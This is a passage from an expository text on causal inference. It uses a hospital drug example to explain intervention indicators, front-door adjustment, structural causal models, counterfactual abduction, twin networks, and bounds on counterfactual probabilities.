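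The simplest causal assumption is that recovery is independent of F_X given X. With it, we could estimate the drug's effect directly from the records, but Dawid thinks it is very rarely justifiable. It fails in the hospital example, where 48% of treated patients recover in the idle regime and 60% do when F_X=1. It fails because X is a collider on the path F_X→X←Z→Y in the augmented graph, so conditioning on X opens that path. A patient who got the drug because her doctors chose it is probably a severe case.

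Two weaker assumptions do hold in the hospital graph:

- Severity is independent of F_X.
- Recovery is independent of F_X given treatment and severity.

These two assumptions are enough to derive the adjustment formula. When F_X=1, the recovery rate is the average of the rates for mild and severe patients on the drug, weighted by each group's share of patients. The first assumption lets us take the shares from the records, and the second lets us take the recovery rates from them too.

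We don't need to assume that severity causes treatment. The minister's answer would be the same if some third factor influenced both severity and the doctors' decisions. Without an indicator for severity, the arrow Z→X doesn't represent what would happen if someone changed a patient's severity. Dawid makes the same point about a graph with an instrument, where replacing the instrument's arrow into treatment with an unobserved common cause preserves all the relevant independences.

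An indicator can also separate graphs that are otherwise Markov equivalent. Dawid adds F_A to the three chains in which A and C are independent given B:

| Augmented graph | What it implies about interventions on A |
|---|---|
| F_A→A→B→C | B and C are independent of F_A given A |
| F_A→A←B←C | B and C are independent of F_A |
| F_A→A←B→C | B and C are independent of F_A |

In the graph F_A→A→B→C, setting A can change B and C. In F_A→A←B←C it can't, because A is a collider and blocks the path. If we set A in an experiment and the distribution of B changes, we can therefore rule out both A←B←C and A←B→C, which we could not do by passive observation alone. If the distribution of B stays the same, the experiment can't tell these two graphs apart. To do that, we would need an indicator for B, since setting B can change C in A←B→C but not in A←B←C.

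With an indicator for every variable, no two different augmented graphs are equivalent, and every arrow has a causal meaning. Dawid warns against adding all the indicators by habit, because each one brings in strong assumptions about how distributions in different regimes relate, and these need justification in each case. Richardson and Robins add indicators only for variables on which an intervention is well defined. Their version also covers independences that hold only in some regimes. For example, treatment is independent of severity when the minister decides, but not when the doctors do.

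Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, credits Pearl with pioneering such intervention variables in 1993 and remarks that, for reasons he finds obscure, Pearl seems to have largely dropped them soon afterwards. In the same paper he gives a reason to be content with this kind of model. Someone choosing between actions needs to know the distribution of outcomes under each action and how bad each outcome would be. They can then choose the action with the smallest expected loss. The minister needs the 60% and the 40%, and does not need to know which of the recovered patients would have recovered anyway. Dawid prefers to call these distributions "hypothetical" rather than "counterfactual", because they concern new patients and contradict nothing that has happened. (He also rejects most uses of counterfactuals.)

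### Two dice and a hidden common cause

All these calculations relied on having the relevant common causes in the graph. Bareinboim and colleagues use a game to show what happens when a common cause is missing. Someone rolls two dice and tells us only their sum X and their difference Y, the first die minus the second. The difference is zero in six of the 36 possible rolls, so P(Y=0) = 1/6. If the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so P(Y=0|X=2) = 1.

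Now suppose the person decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. This is the intervention do(X=2). Misreporting the sum doesn't change the difference between the dice, so P(Y=0|do(X=2)) = 1/6.

No causal graphical model with only X and Y as variables gets all of this right:

| Graph | What the model implies | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| No arrow | P(Y=0 given X=2) = 1/6 | 1 |
| X→Y | P(Y=0 given do(X=2)) = 1 | 1/6 |
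| Y→X | P(X=2 given do(Y=0)) = 1/6 | 1/36 |

X and Y are dependent, so a graph with no arrow between them is wrong. A graph with an arrow in either direction is also wrong, because setting either variable leaves the other unchanged.

We could repair the model by adding the dice to the graph. Ancestral sampling would then work again, since we could sample the two dice and compute their sum and difference. But we can do this only because we know how the game works. A researcher who suspects that unrecorded factors influence both treatment and recovery often doesn't know what they are, how many there are, or how they are distributed.

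Pearl introduced the bidirected edge for this situation, drawn as a dashed arrow with a head at each end. X↔Y means that X and Y share some unobserved influence, without specifying what it is. It allows the two to be associated, but does not imply that changing either would affect the other. The graph for the dice needs only X↔Y, while the graph for the hospital without records of severity needs both X↔Y and X→Y, because treatment also affects recovery.

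### The two definitions

Bidirected edges cause a problem for the definition of a causal graphical model as a graph with a distribution for each variable given its parents. In the graph X↔Y neither variable has a parent, so the model of the dice would consist of separate distributions for the sum and the difference, and would lose the association between them. Adding the joint distribution would restore the association but would still not determine the effects of interventions, as in the case of the two hospitals with identical records.

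Bareinboim and colleagues therefore define a causal Bayesian network as a graph together with a family of distributions, one for each possible intervention, including no intervention at all. In the fully recorded hospital, we can leave each of the three variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so the family has 27 members. For graphs without bidirected edges, the family has to satisfy three conditions:

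- Every distribution in the family has the Markov property for the graph.
- Once we have set all of a variable's parents, further interventions on other variables make no difference to it.
- A variable has the same distribution whether we set its parents to certain values or observe them at those values.

The third condition is the invariance assumption again. Together, the three conditions imply the truncated factorisation, so the seven numbers in the hospital table determine all 27 distributions. So if there are no hidden common causes, it doesn't matter which definition we use.

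Bareinboim and colleagues loosen the conditions for graphs with bidirected edges. A variable can then depend on more than its parents, since it may share hidden influences with other variables. If a hidden influence connects a parent to the variable, setting the parent and observing it are no longer interchangeable. This is why we can't take the 48% recovery rate among treated patients as the answer to the minister's question. A missing arrow still rules out a direct effect, and a missing bidirected edge rules out a hidden common cause.

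This definition specifies what the family of interventional distributions must be like for the graph to be correct, but it does not provide a way to calculate them. Someone still has to obtain the distributions from experiments or derive them from the records.

### Finding the effect without recording severity

Sometimes we can derive an interventional distribution despite a bidirected edge. Suppose again that the drug works only through its concentration in the blood, B, and that nobody records severity. The graph is X→B→Y, with X↔Y for the hidden influence of severity. We can't adjust for severity, but we can calculate the drug's effect in two stages.

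Let the concentration be high in 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated ones. The following recovery rates are consistent with the original hospital table:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with high concentration | 50.5% | 74.5% |
| Recovery with low concentration | 25.5% | 49.5% |

Nothing confounds the effect of treatment on concentration, so we can use the 90% and 10% as they are. Severity confounds the effect of concentration on recovery, but only through treatment, so we can adjust for treatment. Half of all patients get the drug, so if everyone had a high concentration, the recovery rate would be the average of 50.5% and 74.5%, or 62.5%. If everyone had a low one, it would be the average of 25.5% and 49.5%, or 37.5%.

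Combining the stages gives a recovery rate of 0.9 × 62.5% + 0.1 × 37.5% = 60% under do(X=1), and 0.1 × 62.5% + 0.9 × 37.5% = 40% under do(X=0). These match the earlier answers but use no data on severity. This method, called front-door adjustment, depends heavily on the missing edges. It would fail if the drug also helped patients other than through B, or if severity affected how much of the drug reached the blood.

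Front-door adjustment is one application of the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for when we can ignore an observation, swap an intervention for an observation, or drop an intervention. Pearl originally proved the rules using counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues prove them from the conditions on the family of interventional distributions alone, so a researcher can use them without assuming that equations generate the probabilities.

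## Structural causal models and the computation of counterfactuals

With a causal graphical model, we can sample some patients who all get the drug and others who all go without it, but we can't determine how the same patient would do in both cases. Suppose ancestral sampling produces a severely ill woman who gets the drug. Her probability of recovery is 0.4, and in the final draw she recovers. To see how she would have done without the drug, we could set X=0 and repeat the last step, now with a recovery probability of 0.2. But this new draw is independent of the one in which she recovered, so its result could just as well belong to a different severely ill patient.

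A computer usually makes a random draw by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and comparing it with the probability. We can connect the two runs by saving that number and using it again with X=0. Whatever the number represents about the patient, such as a strong immune system, then stays the same in both runs.

### From random draws to equations

Let U be a random number that is uniform on [0,1], which means that its probability of falling in any interval is the interval's length. U is then at most 0.4 with probability 0.4, so we can generate the outcome of a treated severe patient by drawing U and setting Y=1 if U ≤ 0.4. One rule covers every kind of patient:

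Y = 1 if U ≤ P(Y=1|X, Z), and Y = 0 otherwise.

This is a structural equation. It computes recovery from its parents and a noise variable, U, which carries all the chance. Once we know a patient's treatment, severity and U, her outcome is certain. We can rewrite the other two sampling steps in the same way, each with its own noise variable:

Z = 1 if U_Z ≤ 0.5, and Z = 0 otherwise.

X = 1 if U_X ≤ P(X=1|Z), and X = 0 otherwise.

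These three equations, together with three independent uniform noise variables, are a structural causal model of the hospital. We will call it model A.

The same method works for a variable with many possible values, such as a blood concentration. Let F be the variable's cumulative distribution function given its parents, so F(y) is the probability that the variable is at most y. The inverse of F is the quantile function G, where G(u) is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least u. For example, G(0.5) is the median. If we draw U and set Y = G(U), then Y has the right distribution, because G(U) ≤ y exactly when U ≤ F(y), which has probability F(y). De Lara notes that this works for any distribution, with or without jumps.

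If recovery has probability p, then F(0) = 1−p, and the quantile function gives Y=1 when U > 1−p. Model A sets Y=1 when U ≤ p. This is the same rule with 1−U in place of U, except when U = 1−p, which has probability zero, and 1−U is also uniform.

In real applications, the noise stands for everything outside the model that affects a variable. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl 2013, first presented in 1994) uses the example of Bob, who usually goes to a party if Ann does. The noise in Bob's equation could include whether his parents have grounded him and whether he is angry with Ann. We don't have to list such factors, because all that matters is how Bob would respond to each thing Ann might do. The noise can therefore always be reduced to a variable with one value for each possible pattern of response.

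For patients of a given severity, there are four possible patterns. Model A has these shares of each:

| Response to treatment | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 60% (U ≤ 0.6) | 20% (U ≤ 0.2) |
| Recovers only if treated | 20% (0.6 < U ≤ 0.8) | 20% (0.2 < U ≤ 0.4) |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0% | 0% |
| Does not recover either way | 20% (U > 0.8) | 60% (U > 0.4) |

### The definition and its answers on three rungs

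In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, a structural causal model has four parts:

- a set of noise variables, also called exogenous or background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- a set of observed variables, also called endogenous variables
- a function for each observed variable, which computes its value from its parents and its noise
- a probability distribution over the noise variables.

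We get the model's causal graph by drawing an arrow to each variable from every observed variable in its equation.

The equations are assignments, so it matters which variable is on the left-hand side. Suppose that the drug concentration in a patient's blood is B = 2D + U_B, where D is the dose. We could rearrange this as D = (B − U_B)/2, which has the same solutions. As a structural equation, though, it would mean that changing the concentration in a patient's blood changes the dose she received.

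If we fix the values of all the noise variables, the equations determine every observed variable. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore let a full set of noise values, u, represent an individual patient. Let Y(u) be the solution for Y, and let Y_x(u) be the solution after we replace the equation for X with X=x. The answers on all three rungs come from adding up the probabilities of patients:

| Rung | Quantity | Which patients u to count |
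|---|---|---|
| Observational | P(Y=y) | Those with Y(u) = y |
| Interventional | P(Y=y given do(X=x)) | Those with Y_x(u) = y |
| Counterfactual | P(Y_0=y, Y_1=y′) | Those with both Y_0(u) = y and Y_1(u) = y′ |

When the noise is continuous, as in model A, we measure lengths of intervals instead of adding probabilities. A severe patient with U=0.3 recovers if treated and doesn't if untreated. Among severe patients, the probability of recovering if treated is 0.4, and the probability of recovering whether or not they are treated is 0.2. A causal graphical model also gives the 0.4, but it doesn't assign a value to the second probability.

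### Translating between the two kinds of model

Take any structural causal model without feedback loops whose noise variables are independent. If we solve its equations in causal order, each variable depends only on its own noise and the noise of its ancestors. Now consider a variable V with function f and noise U_V. None of V's non-descendants depends on U_V, so learning their values tells us nothing about U_V. This means that

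P(V=v | parents = pa, other non-descendants) = P(f(pa, U_V) = v).

The right-hand side involves no variables except the parents, so the model has the Markov property. The right-hand side is also the distribution of V given its parents, so the equations and the noise together determine exactly one causal graphical model. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the other equations and the noise unchanged. All the other conditional distributions therefore stay the same, which gives the truncated factorisation again.

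Pearl uses this proof to defend the causal Markov assumption. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (Pearl, 2009) gives two assumptions under which the noise variables are independent. One is that the model includes every variable that causes two or more of the others. The other is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle of no correlation without causation, under which any two dependent variables either have a common cause or one influences the other. The Markov property then holds whatever the functions are.

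We can turn a causal graphical model into a structural one by giving each variable its own independent uniform noise. Each variable's equation then applies the quantile function of its distribution given its parents to that noise. By the argument above, the result entails the graphical model we started with. Pearl credits Marek Druzdzel and Herbert Simon with showing in 1993 that every Bayesian network has such a functional counterpart. But other equations with the same probabilities can give different answers to counterfactual questions.

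### Abduction, action and prediction

Consider again the severely ill woman who was treated and recovered. What is the probability that she would have recovered without the drug? Pearl's method has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use what we know about the case to update the distribution of the noise. A treated severe patient recovers only if U ≤ 0.4. The woman recovered, so her U is uniform on [0,0.4].
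2. **Action.** Replace the equation for treatment with X=0 and keep the other equations.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the new equations with the updated noise. She is still a severe case, because the drug doesn't affect severity. An untreated severe patient recovers if U ≤ 0.2, which is half of the range from 0 to 0.4. The probability is therefore 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

Only 20% of all severe patients would recover untreated. Her probability is higher because recovering on the drug is evidence that she is one of the more robust patients.

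The action step is necessary because her U_X is at most 0.8, which gives X=1 under the original equation, so we can't suppose she was untreated (X=0) without changing something. Pearl compares this change to the small "miracle" in the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. For Lewis, "if she had not been treated, she would have recovered" is true if she recovers in the possible world most similar to ours in which she goes untreated. Pearl objects that this leaves open how to measure similarity between worlds. A structural model needs no such measure, because we keep the patient's noise and every equation except the one for treatment.

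The same three steps give an answer for every kind of patient in model A:

| Patient | U after abduction | Chance of recovery under the other treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated, recovered | 0 to 0.8 | 75% |
| Mild, treated, did not recover | 0.8 to 1 | 0% |
| Mild, untreated, recovered | 0 to 0.6 | 100% |
| Mild, untreated, did not recover | 0.6 to 1 | 50% |
| Severe, treated, recovered | 0 to 0.4 | 50% |
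| Severe, treated, did not recover | 0.4 to 1 | 0% |
| Severe, untreated, recovered | 0 to 0.2 | 100% |
| Severe, untreated, did not recover | 0.2 to 1 | 25% |

These answers are consistent with the interventional ones. Of the treated severe patients, the 40% who recovered would have had a 50% chance of recovering without the drug, and the other 60% would have had no chance. The average is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the recovery rate of severe patients when nobody gets the drug.

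We can't carry out abduction in a causal graphical model, because it has no noise variables to update. If we try to include the woman's recovery by computing P(Y=1|do(X=0), Z=1, Y=1), we trivially get 1, because we are considering only untreated severe patients who recover. If we leave her recovery out, we get 0.2, the recovery rate for untreated severe patients in general. Neither calculation uses her recovery on the drug as evidence about how she would do without it.

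Abduction also works when two equations share a noise variable, which is how a structural model represents a hidden common cause. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example of the drug that saves resistant patients and kills everyone else, resistance is a noise variable in the equations for both blood pressure and survival. Patients who go untreated and die make up 48.3% of the population, and those who are also resistant make up only 1.05%. A patient who went untreated and died therefore had a probability of 0.0105/0.483, or about 2%, of being resistant. The drug saves only resistant patients, so the probability that it would have saved this patient is also about 2%. This is much lower than the 25% survival rate if everyone got the drug, because most resistant people already get it, and most of those who don't get it survive anyway.

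### Twin networks

Independent noise variables can become dependent once we condition on evidence. Suppose we know that a patient was treated and recovered, but not how ill she was. She could have had a mild case, or a severe case with a low value of U. Given this evidence, U_Z and U are dependent, and working out the joint distribution of all the noise variables can be laborious in a large model.

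Balke and Pearl avoid this step with what was later called a twin network. It has one copy of the observed variables (Z, X and Y) for what actually happened and another (Z*, X* and Y*) for the hypothetical case. Both copies use the same noise variables, so U has arrows to both Y and Y*. X* has no incoming arrows because we set its value. The counterfactual probability is then an ordinary conditional probability, P(Y*=1|X=1, Y=1), which standard algorithms for Bayesian networks can compute.

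We can also estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw a value for each noise variable.
2. Compute Z, X and Y from the original equations.
3. Set X*=0, and compute Z* and Y* from the same noise values.
4. Keep the patient if X=1 and Y=1. Otherwise, discard her.
5. Repeat many times, and find the share of the kept patients with Y*=1.

Out of 1,000 patients, we would expect to keep 80 mild and 160 severe patients who were treated and recovered. The table above shows that 75% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe ones would have recovered untreated, which is 60 + 80 = 140 patients. So in model A, about 58% of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered anyway. This is P(Y_0=1|X=1, Y=1), which we couldn't compute from the hospital's causal graphical model.

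We can also apply d-separation to a twin network. In the hospital's network, every path between X and Y* either passes through Z without a collider there or has a collider at Y. Conditioning on severity alone blocks all of these paths. Whether a patient would recover untreated is therefore independent of whether she was treated, given her severity. Statisticians who start from potential outcomes call this condition ignorability and usually assume it, whereas here it follows from the equations.

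De Lara reaches the same counterfactual distributions without a second network. He takes one solution of the model for each intervention and requires all the solutions to share the same noise. This method also covers questions that compare more than two hypothetical cases.

### When we can recover the noise exactly

After abduction in model A, we know only that the woman's U is somewhere between 0 and 0.4. In other models, we can work out the exact value. De Lara describes a fictitious trial in which patients receive a dose T between 0 and 10, and Y is a measure of their health. At each dose, Y is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of m(T) = 10 sin(πT/14). One structural equation that fits is

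Y = m(T) + U.

Suppose Alice received a dose of 4 and her health was 5. Average health at that dose is about 7.8, so her noise must be 5 − 7.8 = −2.8. At a dose of 6, average health is about 9.7, so her health would have been 9.7 − 2.8 = 6.9 if she had received that dose. Abduction gives a single noise value here, so the answer is a single number instead of a probability.

Alice's equation is invertible because her dose and her health determine her noise. It is an additive noise model, in which the noise is the difference between the actual outcome and the predicted one. We can fit such a model with ordinary regression. PyWhy's library generally uses additive noise or other invertible models when it assigns equations automatically. It can then compute counterfactuals for single cases, such as whether a measurement would still have been an outlier if some other variable had been different.

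Model A can't be invertible, because severe patients in it have three patterns of response and we observe only whether they recovered. But we don't always need the exact value of the noise to get a definite answer. If a severe patient recovered untreated, then U ≤ 0.2, and every severe patient in that range would also have recovered with treatment. This is why some entries in the table of patients are 0% or 100%.

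Both kinds of model treat the counterfactual outcome as a definite fact about the patient. Given her exact U, the woman either would or wouldn't have recovered untreated, and the 50% reflects our uncertainty about U. Alice's counterfactual is a single value, 6.9, rather than a probability because the model assumes that her noise shifts her health by the same amount at every dose, which data on one outcome per patient don't establish.

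Schölkopf and colleagues see interventional and counterfactual questions as the ends of a continuum. At the interventional end, we predict the result of an action with no information about the particular case, and at the counterfactual end, we know the values of all the noise variables. If we have some information about the noise but not enough to determine it, the question falls in between.

### Where structural equations came from

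Researchers used causal equations decades before anyone defined causal graphical models. In the path diagrams that Sewall Wright introduced into genetics, each variable was a linear function of its causes and an unobserved remainder, and a number on each arrow gave the strength of the influence. Economists and social scientists later adopted similar equations. Pearl notes that in all these fields the equations were deterministic, and that probability was needed only because some of the variables were unobserved.

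Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo with the idea that such equations describe hypothetical experiments. In 1943 Haavelmo considered a pair of equations in which each of two variables influences the other:

y = ax + ε₁

x = by + ε₂

Haavelmo showed that ax is not the average value of y among cases where we observe x, so a can't be read as a statistical summary of the data. He explained its meaning with "a problem of government planning", in which a government adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. He added government spending to the equation for income and left the equations for consumption and investment unchanged. In modern notation, a is how much the average of y changes per unit of x under do(x).

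Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, tried to define when a parameter in a system of simultaneous linear equations has a causal interpretation. They interpreted systems with mutual influence in terms of an underlying causal chain, which the simultaneous equations either approximate or describe at equilibrium. They also simplified Haavelmo's procedure by "wiping out" the equation for the controlled variable instead of adding a term to it. This is the action step in Pearl's method. Removing a variable's equation corresponds to removing the arrows into that variable in a causal diagram. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, Pearl made this connection at a lecture in Uppsala in 1991, when Peter Spirtes showed a slide of how a causal diagram changes if someone manipulates a variable.

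The meaning of the equations remained controversial. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger claimed that ax in an equation like Haavelmo's is the expected value of y if x were fixed. The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it couldn't be, because ax differs from the expected value of y given x. Both cited Haavelmo, and Pearl thinks both were right, since Goldberger was describing an intervention and Wermuth an observation.

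Not all economists accept Pearl's account of this history. In *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto emphasise a different part of Haavelmo's work. In their reading, he defined causal effects with hypothetical models in which some inputs vary and all the others are held fixed. They say this made precise the economist's old phrase "other things being equal". They keep the arrows into the controlled variable and split the arrows out of it instead. Pearl replies that the resulting equations and their implications are the same.

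### Pearl's case for starting with equations

Pearl regards the equations as descriptions of mechanisms in the world, and everything else in causal modelling as derived from them. In *On the Classification and Subsumption of Causal Models* (2016), he replied to a correspondent who had complained about the number of different causal models. Pearl wrote that he saw only one framework, the structural causal model, which unifies structural equations, potential outcomes and graphs.

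The unification lets us derive which potential outcomes are independent of which variables. In a structural model, Y_x is the solution for Y after we replace the equation for X with X=x, so these independences follow from the model, as we showed with the twin network. In the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, potential outcomes are undefined basic concepts, and a researcher has to judge the independences directly. Few people have reliable intuitions about whether "recovery if untreated" is independent of treatment given severity. From the structural model we can also derive the rule that a treated patient's actual outcome is her Y_1, because the equation for X already gives X=1 for her and replacing it with X=1 changes nothing.

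Pearl also argues that people find it easier to judge causes than probabilities. Without seeing any statistics, everyone agrees that the price of beans in China is independent of traffic in Los Angeles, because they can't think of anything that would influence both. This argument is persuasive, but it supports causal graphs as much as it supports equations, since we can ask whether a graph is missing a common cause without specifying any functions.

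His argument from medical practice is more specific to equations. A doctor usually decides on a treatment after examining the patient, and the treatment may change the symptoms she found. Suppose a patient has a fever, and the drug lowers fevers. If we set X=1 in a causal graphical model and then condition on fever, we get the prospects of patients who have a fever despite the drug. The doctor wants to know about patients who had a fever before it. In a structural model, we can use the fever to update the noise and then change the treatment. (We could also answer the question in a graphical model with separate variables for fever before and after treatment, if we had data on both.)

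Pearl gives three reasons for preferring deterministic equations with unobserved inputs to treating probabilities as basic. He associates this view with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held that the laws of nature are deterministic and that chance reflects our ignorance.

- **Generality.** We can reproduce any probabilistic model with equations and noise, while probabilistic models can only approximate deterministic equations as a limiting case.
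- **Intuition.** People think of causes as deterministic, and the quantum experiments that conflict with this view strike them as surprising.
- **Expressiveness.** Concepts such as the probability that one event happened because of another can't be defined with conditional probabilities alone.

The argument from generality is weaker than it seems, because many sets of equations match the same probabilities and we can't use the probabilities to choose between them. The argument from intuition explains why the equations feel natural, but people could share an intuition that is wrong about the world. The argument from expressiveness is the strongest of the three. Model A gives a definite probability that the woman would have recovered without the drug, while the corresponding graphical model gives none. How strongly this favours equations depends on whether we need to answer such questions.

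## Many structural models behind one graphical model

For the severely ill woman who recovered on the drug, model A gave a 50% chance that she would have recovered without it. That figure depends on how we chose to write the equation for recovery. In model A, every severe patient who would recover untreated would also recover on the drug. But the hospital's probabilities require only that 20% of severe patients recover untreated and 40% recover on the drug. They don't determine how much the two groups overlap.

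### Three models of one hospital

We can keep model A's equations for severity and treatment and write a different equation for recovery. In model B, the rule depends on the treatment:

- An untreated patient recovers if U ≤ P(Y=1|X=0, Z).
- A treated patient recovers if U > 1 − P(Y=1|X=1, Z).

In model C, each patient has two independent uniform noise values, U₀ and U₁:

- An untreated patient recovers if U₀ ≤ P(Y=1|X=0, Z).
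- A treated patient recovers if U₁ ≤ P(Y=1|X=1, Z).

The events U ≤ p and U > 1−p both have probability p, so for every combination of treatment and severity, the chance of recovery is the same in all three models. They have the same causal graph and the same causal graphical model, and they agree on every observational and interventional probability. But they divide the patients differently by how they would respond to the drug:

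| Response to treatment | Mild: A | Mild: B | Mild: C | Severe: A | Severe: B | Severe: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 60% | 40% | 48% | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| Recovers only if treated | 20% | 40% | 32% | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0% | 20% | 12% | 0% | 20% | 12% |
| Does not recover either way | 20% | 0% | 8% | 60% | 40% | 48% |

Patients who recover only if untreated are the ones the drug would harm. The models disagree about how many of them there are, and about what would have happened to patients who have already been through the hospital:

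| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the woman would have recovered untreated | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Share of treated patients who recovered that would have recovered anyway | 58% | 17% | 33% |
| Share of all patients the drug would harm | 0% | 20% | 12% |
| Share of all patients the drug would help | 20% | 40% | 32% |

Each model could describe a real drug. Model A would suit a drug that adds to the body's own defences, so that anyone who would recover without the drug also recovers with it. Model B would suit a drug that suppresses the immune system, saving patients whose immune response is dangerously strong but harming those who need that response to recover. Model C would suit a drug if recovery on it depended on something unrelated to recovery without it, such as how quickly the liver breaks the drug down.

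### Couplings and bounds

Treating every severe patient would show us the distribution of Y_1 in that group, and treating none would show us the distribution of Y_0. A coupling is a joint distribution of two outcomes whose separate distributions are already fixed. Unlike a causal graphical model, a structural model includes a coupling of Y_0 and Y_1.

For severe patients, the coupling comes down to one number. Let q be the share who recover either way. Since 40% recover if treated and 20% recover if untreated, q determines the other three shares:

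| | Recovers if untreated | Does not recover if untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers if treated | q | 0.4 − q | 0.4 |
| Does not recover if treated | 0.2 − q | 0.4 + q | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so q is between 0 and 0.2. The woman's chance of recovering untreated, q/0.4, is therefore between 0 and 0.5, and the share of severe patients the drug would harm, 0.2 − q, is between 0 and 0.2.

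Among mild patients, 80% recover if treated and 60% recover if untreated. These shares add up to 140%, so the two groups must overlap in at least 40% of patients. The share who recover either way is therefore between 40% and 60%, and the share harmed is again between 0% and 20%. So for the whole hospital, the drug harms between 0% and 20% of patients.

Models A and B are at opposite ends of these ranges. We can combine them by adding a hidden coin flip to each patient's noise and using model A's rule for heads and model B's for tails. Adjusting the coin's bias lets us reach any point in between, so the hospital's one graphical model has infinitely many structural models behind it.

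The same freedom exists for outcomes with many possible values. Dawid describes a construction in which each patient has a uniform noise value for each treatment, and that treatment's quantile function turns the value into an outcome. The noise values can have any joint distribution in which each is uniform on its own. Such a distribution is called a copula. Model A uses the same value for both treatments, model B uses U and 1−U, and model C uses independent values. Dawid calls the representation of probabilities by equations "highly non-unique".

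He is interested in cases such as one in which a patient takes a drug, develops a harmful condition and sues the manufacturer. The court wants to know the probability that she would have stayed well without the drug. Different structural models that fit the same data can give different probabilities, so he thinks we may have to accept an interval.

Data on more variables can sometimes narrow the interval. Suppose a trial in the hospital found recovery rates of 60% with the drug and 40% without it, and nobody recorded severity. The patients who would recover with the drug and those who would recover without it might then not overlap at all, so the drug could harm up to 40% of patients. Recording severity lowers this limit to 20%, because it shows that the two groups must overlap among mild patients.

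### Response functions

Balke and Pearl developed a general method for finding such bounds. It starts from noise in its reduced form, with one value for each pattern of response, which they call a response-function variable. In the example of Ann and Bob, Bob has four patterns. He might never go, always go, follow Ann (go only if she does) or avoid her (go only if she doesn't). Suppose Bob goes 90% of the time when Ann goes and 10% of the time when she doesn't. This gives three equations for the four probabilities:

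P(follow) + P(always) = 0.9

P(avoid) + P(always) = 0.1

P(never) + P(follow) + P(avoid) + P(always) = 1

If Ann and Bob are both absent tonight, we can ask how likely it is that Bob would be here if Ann were. His absence rules out "always" and "avoid", so the probability is P(follow) / (P(never) + P(follow)). The equations imply that the denominator is 0.9, but they allow P(follow) to be anything from 0.8 to 0.9.

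If Bob only misses Ann's parties because he is angry with her and does the opposite of what she does, then P(avoid) = 0.1 and P(follow) = 0.9, and the answer is 100% because his absence tonight proves he isn't angry. If he only misses them because he is ill or busy, then P(avoid) = 0 and P(follow) = 0.8. Balke and Pearl give 90% for this case, but the equations give 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, because Bob's absence is slight evidence that he is ill or busy tonight.

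The same procedure works for larger models. The known probabilities become linear equations for the probabilities of the response functions, and a computer looks for the lowest and highest answers consistent with them. If the query is also linear, linear programming finds the exact bounds, and for small problems it can produce them as formulas. For other queries, the search can get stuck at a local optimum and report bounds that are too narrow. We can also add beliefs that don't come from the data. Someone convinced that Bob is never spiteful can set P(avoid) = 0, which leaves 89% as the only possible answer.

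The number of response functions grows quickly. Recovery in the hospital has two yes-or-no parents, which makes four combinations of parent values and 2⁴ = 16 response functions. We needed only four for each level of severity because we never asked what would have happened if a severe case had been mild. Heckerman and Shachter count the same way in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, where a "state of the world" is whatever determines the consequence of each available act. With *a* acts and *c* possible consequences, we need to distinguish at most *cᵃ* states. Eleven possible doses and a yes-or-no outcome give up to 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

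Assumptions about mechanisms can rule some of these out. In one of Heckerman and Shachter's examples, a doctor recommends for or against a treatment. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not be cured. That makes 16 states, but four are impossible if the recommendation can affect the cure only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment.

Balke and Pearl apply response functions to trials with this structure, in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment. The assignment is an instrument, which does not by itself identify the average effect of the treatment, but the method gives bounds on that effect that hold however compliance and response are related.

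### Separating the coupling from the rest of the model

In a structural model, the coupling is implicit in the equations, and changing an equation usually changes the separate distributions too. De Lara proposes specifying the coupling directly. His canonical representation of a structural model consists of its causal graphical model and, for each variable, a joint distribution of the values it would take under every setting of its parents. He proves that all counterfactual questions have the same answers in two structural models with independent noise variables exactly when the models have the same canonical representation. For example, replacing U with 1−U throughout model A changes the equations but not the canonical representation.

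He illustrates the range of choices with the fictitious dose trial, in which m(T) is average health at dose T and Alice, on a dose of 4, was 2.8 below average. De Lara gives three models that fit the trial equally well:

- **Additive noise.** Health is m(T) + U. Alice is 2.8 below average at every dose, and patients keep the same rank at every dose.
- **Sign flip.** Health is m(T) + U for doses below 5 and m(T) − U for doses above 5. Since −U has the same distribution as U, the results of the trial don't change. But Alice would be 2.8 above average at a dose of 6, and the ranks of all the patients would be reversed.
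- **Gaussian process.** Each patient has her own random curve of health against dose. Her deviations from the average at any two doses are jointly normal, and the further apart the doses are, the weaker the correlation between them. It is about 0.61 between doses 4 and 6, and about 0.01 between doses 4 and 10.

With these equations we can work out the consequences for Alice and for the trial population:

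| | Additive noise | Sign flip | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's health at dose 6 | 6.9 | 12.6 | 8.0 on average, standard deviation 0.8 |
| Alice's health at dose 10 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 7.8 on average, standard deviation 1.0 |
| Share of patients worse off at dose 6 than at dose 4 | 0% | 17% | 1.5% |

In the Gaussian process model, Alice's result at dose 4 is somewhat informative about how she would do at dose 6 but gives almost no information about dose 10, where our best prediction is close to the average for everyone. In the additive model, her result is equally informative about every dose.

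De Lara also has a procedure, called normalisation, for choosing a coupling when the outcomes aren't normally distributed:

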